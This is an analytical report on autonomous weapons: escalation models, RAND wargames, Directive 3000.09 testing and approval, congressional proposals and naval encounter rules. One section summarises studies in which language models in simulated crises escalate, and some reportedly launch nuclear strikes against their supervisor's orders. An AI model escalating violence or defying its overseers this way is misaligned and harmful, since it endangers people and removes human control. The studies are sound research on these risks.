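If the five forces responded to each other every second, the model predicts that their rate of fire would grow by a 48-digit factor in ten minutes. Real forces would run out of weapons long before then. If each has 50 weapons ready, starts by firing one, and responds every thirty seconds, all five will run out after about six and a half minutes. The exchange then ends before people intervene, but only because the forces have fired all 250 weapons. They would also be unable to defend themselves, which might tempt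 a government to use any larger weapons it had left.

A cap on the shots a force may fire without a person's approval works earlier. If the cap were three shots a round, each force would fire about 55 shots in ten minutes instead of 225, if we ignore the limit on weapons. The exchange would stop growing after three and a half minutes but would not end, because each force would keep firing three shots a round. An allowance for the whole engagement would end it. If each launcher had to stop after ten shots until a person renewed its permission, all five forces would stop firing after about two and a half minutes. The drawback is that an enemy who learned the allowance could send an eleventh missile, and the launcher could not fire at it until a person renewed its permission.

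Delays don't change the growth factor, but they reduce the number of rounds in the same ten minutes. If software had to wait two minutes before any counterattack, the exchange would grow to 2.5 times its original size instead of 38. A ship can't wait two minutes to shoot down a missile, but it usually doesn't need to, because destroying a missile harms nobody and gives the other side little reason to respond. The k for an interception is therefore close to zero. A navy could let machines intercept missiles immediately but require them to wait before counterattacking. This approach fails if an interceptor hits an aircraft, as a Patriot interceptor did in 2003.

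Waiting is also dangerous for a force that may not survive the first attack, which is why the swarms Altmann and Sauer describe fire at once. A force that can survive an attack and still fight has much less need to respond automatically.

The most reliable remedy is to lower k, which is how strongly each force responds to the others, since five forces settle down whenever k is below 0.25. The model treats k as constant, but real forces may respond much more strongly once people have died.

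### RAND's wargame with autonomous forces

Automated forces reacted to one another in a game at RAND. *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with the project's leader, Yuna Wong, describes the game's setting as a future in which China dominates its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. All four countries have AI and autonomous weapons. The designers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed lead to escalation at machine speed.

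They had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring, but the fighting escalated until people died. Wong recalled that it was "a different game after that". Lin-Greenberg found something similar in his experiments on drone losses, where losing a crew drew much harsher responses than losing a drone.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in a wargame, and that the machines escalated in ways the players had not expected and could not manage. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve. Like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, this works only if the other side can see it. A rival can't see a software setting and may not believe an announcement about it. RAND's researchers also expected machines to be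 worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

RAND calls the work exploratory. The result is weaker evidence than Lin-Greenberg's because RAND had no matching game in which the same countries fought without autonomous weapons, so the players might have escalated anyway. The people running a tabletop game also have to decide how its imaginary autonomous weapons behave. Planners can use such a game to find problems they had not thought of, but not to estimate how likely those problems are.

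### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have also replaced the human players with language models. In the best-known early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had one model play eight imaginary countries. Each day for 14 days, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now long out of date. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and none reduced tensions over a game. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback.

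*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that peaceful actions were more common and that violent and nuclear ones were outliers. Headlines about models launching nuclear weapons left out how rarely this happened. The scoring also gives those outliers great weight. A nuclear attack scores 60 points and a peace offer scores minus 2, so it takes 30 peace offers to cancel out one nuclear attack. This weighting is reasonable as a judgement of harm, but it means that a high average score does not describe how a model usually behaves.

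*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The players first decided whether to let a new AI weapon fire automatically, use it only for targeting or hold fire. They then learned that the president had chosen automatic fire and that the weapon had misfired, causing Chinese casualties, and they recommended what to do next. The models and experts agreed considerably but differed in important ways. Even full agreement would not show that the models chose well, since nobody knows which response would have kept the peace.

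#### Can users reduce the escalation?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum, a computer scientist, and Panter, the former naval officer who has studied uncrewed vessels, tested simple ways to reduce the escalation. They reused the design of Rivera's game with a small open model, Mistral-7B. They changed the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, and separately added a few dozen words to its instructions. They ran each version ten times.

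| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Short summary of research on escalation | Not quite a point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the last instruction, the model also launched no nuclear attacks. The unmodified model had averaged 0.08 per country per game, or about six across all ten games. The difference may be weaker evidence than it looks, because if most of the six came from a single exchange, another set of ten games might have had none by chance.

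Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but their results support a narrower claim. They tested one small model, and it still escalated over the 14 days even with the best instruction. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every threat would have scored very well. An instruction of fewer than 50 words more than halved the escalation, so a different instruction of similar length could presumably increase it.

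#### The 2026 simulations

According to Fujimoto and Benz, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not remove the problem. Kenneth Payne of King's College London found that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulations.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected to see the same. They work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and had AI players act as two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The countries avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and both still found ways to back down. The countries used nuclear weapons against each other only in the third version, when the side with the new weapons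 was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

This suggests that escalation may come from the game's goals. Other researchers blame the models' training texts, which cover threats and nuclear strategy far more than calming a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move they liked, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. Running one model a thousand times would not solve this, because every run would have the same bias. They propose using one model and varying the goals and menus separately, which would take only a few hundred runs.

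They also found that a model's output sometimes follows the historical record instead of the situation in the game. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 no matter what had happened earlier.

#### Advice to commanders and missile defence

This matters when a commander's staff ask a language model for options, because they have to state a goal and may supply a list of possible actions. Either could unintentionally affect how aggressive the advice is. A sensible precaution is to ask the same question several times with different goals, different wording and no list. If the advice changes from a protest to an air strike, it depends more on how the staff asked than on the crisis. Staff in a hurry may skip these repeats, and automation bias makes it easy to treat the first answer as a neutral assessment.

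The simulations provide little evidence about missile-defence software. Aegis and Patriot apply preset rules to radar tracks; they do not read descriptions of a crisis or weigh a country's interests. Their known errors come from faulty data and badly chosen rules, so a model's threats of nuclear war in a text game do not help predict how often Patriot will mistake a jet for a missile.

The simulations do not test a flash war either. Each turn in Rivera's game represents a day, which would give real leaders plenty of time to overrule the machine. A test of the swarm argument would need two sides' actual control programs, or good imitations of them, reacting to each other within seconds.

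### Why armed forces may hold back

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that states will be as reckless as these arguments require, though his article is mostly about nuclear forces. He worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, and earlier ran the experiments on automation bias with Kahn.

His first reply is that militaries want their systems to work, and a system with serious safety flaws doesn't work. An AI early-warning system, for example, would have to learn from simulated attacks because there are almost no real ones. Officers know this, and one of the main obstacles to adopting AI in the American military is that they find it hard to validate.

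Patriot is a difficult case for this reply. The US Army wanted it to work, but sent it to war in 2003 even though tests had shown that it misclassified aircraft. Horowitz himself cites those shootdowns as an example of false confidence. He argues that people at first trust a new technology more than its performance justifies, may trust it too little after some accidents, and with experience learn how far to trust it. If he is right, militaries' wish for reliable systems protects them least when a system is new, because they are then most likely to think it already works.

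Horowitz also argues that leaders want to decide for themselves whether a conflict grows, above all when nuclear weapons are involved. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said they will keep AI out of the key decisions on nuclear use. For conventional weapons, the Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* similarly predicts that in a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, American leaders would fear escalation and limit autonomous weapons to tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying smart mines.

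But leaders sometimes limit their own choices on purpose, as RAND's players did to show resolve. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders. Leaders may prefer a system that acts without them if they fear being killed before they can give an order.

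The reply that leaders would keep control is also weaker for ships than for nuclear forces. Leaders would never give up control over a nuclear launch, but for decades navies have let guns and missiles fire automatically at threats such as a cruise missile six seconds away, because the ships would otherwise be hit.

### How a fast conventional war could create nuclear pressure

Third, Horowitz argues that the risk depends on how confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as its second-strike capability. A state that is sure some of its weapons will survive can take time to check an alarm and keep people in charge, while one that is unsure has a reason to automate. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted to do so than the United States, and that Russia's interest in nuclear-armed uncrewed submarines may come from the weakness of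 its conventional forces.

A larger missile force is more likely to keep some launchers after an attack. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of a country's mobile missile launchers. If the country has 20, the attacker has about a 12% chance of destroying them all. If it has 100, the chance is about 3 in 100,000. If AI surveillance raises the attacker's success rate to 99% per launcher, those chances rise to about 82% and 37%. These percentages are hypothetical and assume that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. In practice, one flaw in the attacker's tracking could save many launchers at once, and one flaw in the defender's camouflage could expose them all.

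A conventional war could lower a state's confidence in its nuclear forces even if nobody targets its nuclear weapons, because the radars and command posts that an attacker destroys may also serve those forces. If the war moves at machine speed, the government may fear losing its remaining radars and command posts before its leaders can meet. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) applies Cold War thinking about this kind of escalation to AI.

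Such a government can protect its ability to retaliate in two ways. It can adopt "launch on warning", which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. A false alarm can then start a nuclear war. Or it can give commanders in the field advance permission to fire, but then a local commander's mistake can start one. Leaders under time pressure also tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgements, so they may be less likely to question an alarm.

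Horowitz gives several reasons to think this danger is smaller than it looks. Nuclear states already plan for losing a conventional war quickly, and such a defeat would not necessarily stop them from retaliating. An attacker that finds a mobile launcher may still miss it, because it can move before the missile arrives, and the attacker would have to hit all the launchers at nearly the same time. Submarines are even harder to track, because underwater drones have small batteries and communicate poorly. AI might also help the defender by recognising a launch sooner and giving leaders more time to think. Horowitz admits there is almost no evidence yet on either side.

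Altmann and Sauer answer that an attack does not need to be feasible to cause alarm. The possibility that swarms could disable its antennas, air intakes or missile submarines will make a nuclear state more nervous, even if its rival has no confidence that such an attack would succeed.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a study of AI in crises between nuclear powers, found that gaps in knowledge about a rival's algorithms increased escalation only once fighting had begun below the nuclear threshold. The war with Iran could not test this, because Iran has no nuclear weapons. In a war between two nuclear powers, a navy might send uncrewed craft after enemy submarines as part of ordinary fighting, without knowing which submarines carried nuclear missiles. The other side would know which ones did, and might conclude that its rival was trying to destroy its ability to retaliate.

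## Testing and approving a system before it is deployed

A government can test its own software and refuse to field a weapon that fails, though it cannot test a rival's. The US rules for this are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive, first issued in 2012, does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The 2023 version is 24 pages long, up from 15, and adds a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposes no major new limits.

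### Which weapons need senior review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before any unit uses it in operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

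Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are supervised automatic weapons that defend a base, a crewed ship or a deployed uncrewed craft, as long as they fire at objects rather than people. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot all appear to fit this exemption in their automatic modes. The review therefore applies mainly to weapons that search for targets, such as Israel's Harpy, while the weapons with the longest public record of hitting the wrong target need only ordinary testing and approval. The exemption is defensible because crews need such weapons to survive a missile attack and decades of use have exposed many of their faults.

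An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. An attack boat approved for the open ocean would presumably need one before it searched for targets in the Strait of Hormuz, though officials have to decide which changes are substantial.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe a recent law that requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration. They suggest also requiring notice when a waiver runs past that duration, since an open-ended waiver could otherwise last for years without much scrutiny.

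### What the weapon's developers must show

Before an autonomous weapon is deployed, reviewers check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They check that trained operators can understand its controls, see its current status and switch it off. They also check that lawyers have reviewed it, that engineers can reprogram it quickly after an error, and that someone will monitor it for changes in its data or surroundings.

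The directive sets no maximum number of hours or square miles. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. An uncrewed boat that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it has to stop once it reaches those limits. If the commander set very wide limits, the boat could still search for targets for days.

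The directive sets no maximum error rate either. It tells developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and adds that this doesn't mean never engaging targets. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but contains none itself.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and even between functions of the same weapon. A person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and must do so with care and within the law of war and the rules of engagement. The weapon can then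 operate on its own. In a separate paper, the Congressional Research Service (2026) states that the requirement does not mean a human must be in the loop.

The U.S. military's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human operator to be in the loop, since it sets out how to get approval for weapons that choose their own targets. Officials sometimes describe it as if it did. One official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That may describe how American forces behave.

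Some weapons remain semi-autonomous only because of how their owners use them. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can apparently carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. Tan also considers an operator who sends a swarm after a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks. The same question would arise if a flotilla of small boats scattered among fishing vessels, where a mistake would be much easier to make.

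Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The directive's standard of human judgment depends heavily on testing. If the last human decision comes at launch, the commander is relying on a prediction of what the weapon will do, and most of the evidence for that prediction comes from tests.

### How many clean trials are enough

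Suppose that in each trial testers present a weapon with a craft it should not attack, and it fails if it attacks. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual standard is 95% confidence, so testers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a weapon gets through n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

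| Clean trials | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

At 50 trials a day, 300,000 trials would take more than 16 years. One failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000, and if engineers then changed the software to fix the fault, strictly speaking the count should start again. A weapon also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure, while at 1 in a million it has a 74% chance. Even at 1 in 100,000, 500 encounters a day would produce nearly two wrongful shots a year.

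The formula also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If 1% of encounters are hard, such as an airliner climbing out of a military airfield, then 300,000 representative trials include only 3,000 hard encounters. Testers could then say only that the weapon fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 hard encounters. That may be good enough on an ordinary day but not during a raid, when many encounters may be hard.

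A cheaper way to collect a large number of trials is to run the software aboard ships with its connection to the weapons switched off, and record when it would have fired. Ten ships that each meet 500 harmless craft a day would collect 300,000 trials in 60 days. Many would be repeated sightings of the same ferries and airliners, so they would provide less evidence than 300,000 independent trials. They also would not measure how well the weapon stops an attack.

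### What simulation adds

A simulator can run a million engagements overnight, including ones too rare or dangerous to stage, such as an airliner crossing a missile raid. Simulation is also the only practical way to repeat a large set of tests after every software update. Under the directive, testers are to use modelling and simulation whenever feasible to check that changes have not weakened a weapon's safety features.

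More simulation runs reduce statistical uncertainty, but they can't reveal anything that the simulation leaves out. Suppose the simulation reproduces 99.9% of real encounters accurately, and the weapon fails in 1% of the remaining ones. Those failures alone amount to 1 in 100,000 encounters, and the testers would never see them, even after a billion runs. In 1988, for example, a simulation might easily have left out the atmospheric conditions that let the Vincennes pick up IFF replies from a distant airfield.

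Live tests are still necessary, partly to find out where simulations are wrong. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the Pentagon for Congress, recommends involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development and using "digital twins", which are detailed computer models of a particular system. It found that the Pentagon's test policies only partly followed these practices.

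### Why testing one system is not enough

Several of the accidents involved two pieces of equipment that had to work together, and each might have passed its own tests. Testers have to try equipment in combination to cover such interactions, and the number of combinations rises quickly. If eight forces share an area and each has two versions of its software in service, there are 256 combinations (2^8), and 300,000 trials of each would total about 77 million. Testing the forces two at a time reduces this to 112 combinations but misses any fault that appears only when three or more are present.

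Allies can bring their equipment to a joint exercise if they are willing to reveal how it works. The directive requires testers to analyse unexpected behaviour but does not expressly require trials alongside allied systems. Hostile software is harder to test against because testers have to guess how it behaves. The enemy can also change it after the test, so good results against last year's drones are weak evidence of how a system will respond to this year's.

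### The order to revise the directive

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 set a 3 September deadline for the revised directive and ordered a review every year after. The White House wants agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to test AI systems rigorously for security and function. It asked for standard testing methods within 120 days and plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

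As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a new text without announcing it, as it did with the April 2026 targeting doctrine. By law it must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, but the committees need not publish what they receive.

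A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, sent Defense Secretary Hegseth six questions. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks recommended by decision-support software, and whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. He also asked about protection for civilians in host countries and about staff to deal with civilian harm. The other two questions concerned the risk that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego wanted answers by 26 June, but none appears to be public. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has also said little about which weapons have gone through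 the existing review.

### Proposals in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules for autonomous weapons on 10 June, in the draft defence bill for 2027. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these weapons but would make the senior review a legal requirement. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. It could then estimate real error rates from far more encounters than any test programme could stage.

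The House version is less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying the person responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate draft doesn't mention the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still use it. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

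### A smaller test office and a new command

Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon's independent test office would check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises a GAO audit of cuts to that office. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reduction from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, though the number had risen to 45 by September. The office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in the next. Some programmes had finished testing or ended, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. But as of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast routes for buying weapons. Its staff also reported gaps in their expertise on electronic warfare, which includes the jamming and deception that can defeat identification.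 GAO did not find a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault as a result.

Another GAO survey, in October, covered ten military AI projects. Some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use and that three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. For weapons that need senior review, the directive requires a monitoring plan before fielding.

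On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to start operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The president can create the command himself, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need a new law. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not support the command in this year's defence authorisation bill.

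The Senate draft would set up a similar command and let it run its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Drone operators probably know best what realistic conditions look like. But a command meant to field drones quickly would have a reason to pass them, so an independent test office would then matter more.

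### Quick approval or longer testing

Delaying new defences also carries a risk, because crews already face drones that those defences could stop. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

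Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of getting the information they need, and officials must accept another service's test results for the same equipment and use. Officials can also issue temporary or conditional approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Most of this is sensible, but a test result from a desert base may not apply to a ship beside an airline route.

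The argument against fielding a system early is that crews are left to find its errors in combat. A rough calculation can compare this risk with the risk of delay. Suppose a new automatic defence stops 95% of attacking drones instead of 90%, and a group of ships faces ten drones a month. Delaying the system six months for more testing would let three additional drones through (60 × 5%). In that time, at 500 encounters a day, the system would have judged about 91,000 harmless craft. If a wrongful shot is as bad as a drone getting through, early fielding makes sense only if the system would make fewer than three errors in those 91,000 encounters, or about 1 in 30,000. Showing that the system meets this standard takes about 91,000 trials without an error.

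Commanders could reduce that number to about 9,100 clean trials by restricting automatic fire to a sector that had all of the attacks but only a tenth of the harmless traffic. These inputs are invented, but they support temporary approvals with narrow limits, which commanders can widen as evidence builds up, rather than unrestricted approval because the need is urgent.

More testing is not always enough to prevent errors. Tests before 2003 had shown that the Patriot air defense system misclassified aircraft, but the Army sent it to war without fully fixing the problem.

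### British and Chinese policy

Britain's standard is similarly flexible. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British rules on military AI (JSP 936) call for "appropriate human oversight", and related policy refers to "context-appropriate human involvement". The British government has said that this can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance, so a person need not approve each attack. Unlike the United States, Britain has said that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, though what that promise rules out depends on what "fully" means.

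China does not appear to have published a comparable procedure for testing and approving autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists China separately from the states that support a ban and those that oppose one. In UN talks, China has defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly. Among other conditions, they must be impossible to stop once they have started. Outsiders can therefore learn little from China's diplomatic position about the tests a Chinese weapon must pass before a ship carries it.

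### A checklist for assessors

An assessor should first ask how many independent trials the weapon has had in the conditions where it will operate. If there were no failures, the assessor should divide three by that number to get an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. The checks below need far fewer trials than showing that the failure rate is low. Each is based on a known failure, so a weapon could pass them all and still fail in a new way. If a weapon fails a check, commanders may still be able to use it safely by restricting where, when or at what it can fire.

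| Check before deployment | Failure it would probably have caught |
|---|---|
| Do the target criteria match the weapons the enemy actually has in this area? | Patriot and the British Tornado, 2003: the criteria covered missiles from all over the world |
| Have the developers fixed the misidentifications that earlier tests found? | Patriot, 2003: tests had already shown that it misclassified tracks |
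| Does the crew get a warning when IFF or a data link fails, and has it practised without them? | USS Gettysburg, 2024: the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was failing |
| Can everyone who gives orders see which mode the weapon is in? | Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003: by Hawley's account, an order to get ready caused a launch |
| Does the person who decides to fire see the target's height and whether it is climbing? | USS Vincennes, 1988: the captain's large displays could not show altitude |
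| Does the launcher check its alignment after every move and refuse to fire if it is wrong? | Flight 752, 2020: the launcher's bearings were off by 107 degrees |
| Does the weapon block shots towards friendly craft whose position the crew knows? | Phalanx, 1991 and 1996: it hit the USS Missouri and an aircraft towing a target |
| Can the crew check an unknown aircraft with every friendly force that might own it, even if the flight is secret? | The frigate Hessen, 2024: nobody the crew asked identified the American drone |
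| Does an old target record block a strike until somebody has looked at a recent image? | The school in Minab, 2026: the database still listed it as a military building |
| Can the crew destroy or divert the weapon after an accidental launch? | BrahMos, 2022: the missile flew on until it crashed in Pakistan |
| Will the defence still work if one person fails to pass on a report? | USS Stark, 1987: a lookout's warning did not reach the officer who needed it |

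## Rules for ships and aircraft that meet, and their weakening

Tests can show how an uncrewed boat behaves when it meets a foreign warship, but not how the warship's crew will respond. To anticipate that response, navies rely on a few shared rules about who gives way, how to signal and what not to point at each other. Most of these rules are older than armed drones, and some apply only to craft with people aboard.

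### What the rules require

The 1972 collision regulations (COLREGs) apply to both warships and merchant ships. They determine which of two vessels gives way and which lights and sounds each must use. *COLREG* (2026) requires every vessel to keep a look-out "by sight and hearing" as well as by other available means, and to go slowly enough to avoid a collision. But these traffic rules don't deal with a warship that shadows another or points a gun at it.

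After years of collisions and dangerous low passes, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) summarises its terms. A ship watching the other side's fleet must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Neither side may simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, light up the other's bridge, or get in the way of ships launching aircraft or refuelling. Each side must also warn mariners of dangerous activities three to five days ahead.

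The agreement also helps the two navies communicate and handle complaints discreetly. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) sets out the procedures for American crews, who can use a shared table of short coded signals so that neither side needs to speak the other's language well. A captain who thinks the Russians have broken the agreement reports it promptly and sends a detailed account within 15 working days, preferably with video. The Navy can then raise the case with the Russian naval attaché, expressly not as a diplomatic protest, and the two navies discuss such cases at an annual review.

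The agreement sets no minimum distance. Moscow wanted one, Washington refused, and the two sides still disagreed 45 years later, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*.

The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, or CUES, dates from 2014, and 21 countries around the Pacific have joined it, including China, Russia and the United States. A Japanese blog reproduces most of its English text under the title *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019). The acts to avoid are much the same as in 1972, plus aiming a fire-control radar. But the code is voluntary and describes them only as things a prudent commander "might generally avoid". Crews call each other in English on set radio channels, though they don't have to exchange any information. CUES sets no fixed safe distance either, so captains are to judge one from seven factors, such as visibility, nearby fishing boats and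 the training of the crew.

China long refused an agreement with the United States on the 1972 model because it implied that the two countries were adversaries, as the Americans and Soviets had been, according to the U.S. Department of War. Some Americans also opposed one. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argued that it would give China's navy prestige and a status equal to the US Navy's. The two countries settled for looser arrangements. They have had a forum for military maritime safety since 1998, according to FAS. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) built on CUES and the collision regulations, and the two countries added rules for encounters between aircraft a year later.

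The air rules have several loopholes. Pilots should follow them "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements" (quoted in The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences*, 2015). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, pointed out that the rules don't define a safe distance between aircraft, which leaves split-second decisions to fighter pilots who often lack experience.

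### Whether the 1972 agreement reduced incidents

The US Navy credits the 1972 agreement with having "greatly reduced friction" between the two fleets. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) cites a 1985 article in which the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones found that collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe, though they did not stop.

This is fairly good evidence but not proof, since nobody can observe the same two navies without the agreement. The agreement came during a thaw in relations and shortly before the end of the American war in Vietnam, which had brought the fleets close together, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. But the thaw can't explain everything, because the navies kept holding their reviews through most of the tense early 1980s.

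The agreement has not stopped pilots who mean to intimidate. In February 2017 a Russian Su-24 attack aircraft passed within 200 yards of the destroyer USS Porter in the Black Sea at more than 500 knots, fast enough to cover that distance in under a second. That November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft. The U.S. Naval Institute article raises the question of when such a pass shows hostile intent, which would oblige an American captain to defend the ship.

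CNAS also counts the Soviet navy's deliberate bumping of American warships in the 1980s as a violation of the 1972 agreement. But the best-known case, in February 1988, took place in Soviet territorial waters, where the agreement does not apply. It is more accurate to say that the Soviet captains broke the collision regulations.

### A warship meets an uncrewed boat

Suppose a destroyer is crossing the open ocean in peacetime at 20 knots. Its radar shows a small boat five nautical miles ahead, coming straight at it at 30 knots, so the two will meet in six minutes. The boat belongs to a rival navy and has nobody aboard.

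The duty to keep a look-out by sight and hearing is already difficult to apply to the boat, which has cameras and radar and perhaps an operator ashore who watches the picture. An operator watching through a camera arguably keeps a look-out by sight, but it is less clear that software does. A boat without microphones cannot keep a look-out by hearing.

Giving way is the easiest part of the collision regulations for a machine to follow. When two powered vessels meet head-on, for example, each turns to starboard, and a programmer can encode that rule. But the regulations also expect a mariner to depart from the ordinary rule when following it would be dangerous, which takes judgement.

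If the boat doesn't turn, the destroyer's crew calls it by radio. Under CUES they address it as "unknown station" and add its position, course and speed so that whoever is aboard will know the call is for them. An operator ashore might answer if the boat relays the call. If the link has failed, or the boat is working by itself, nobody answers, and the crew can't tell whether the link is broken or someone is refusing to reply.

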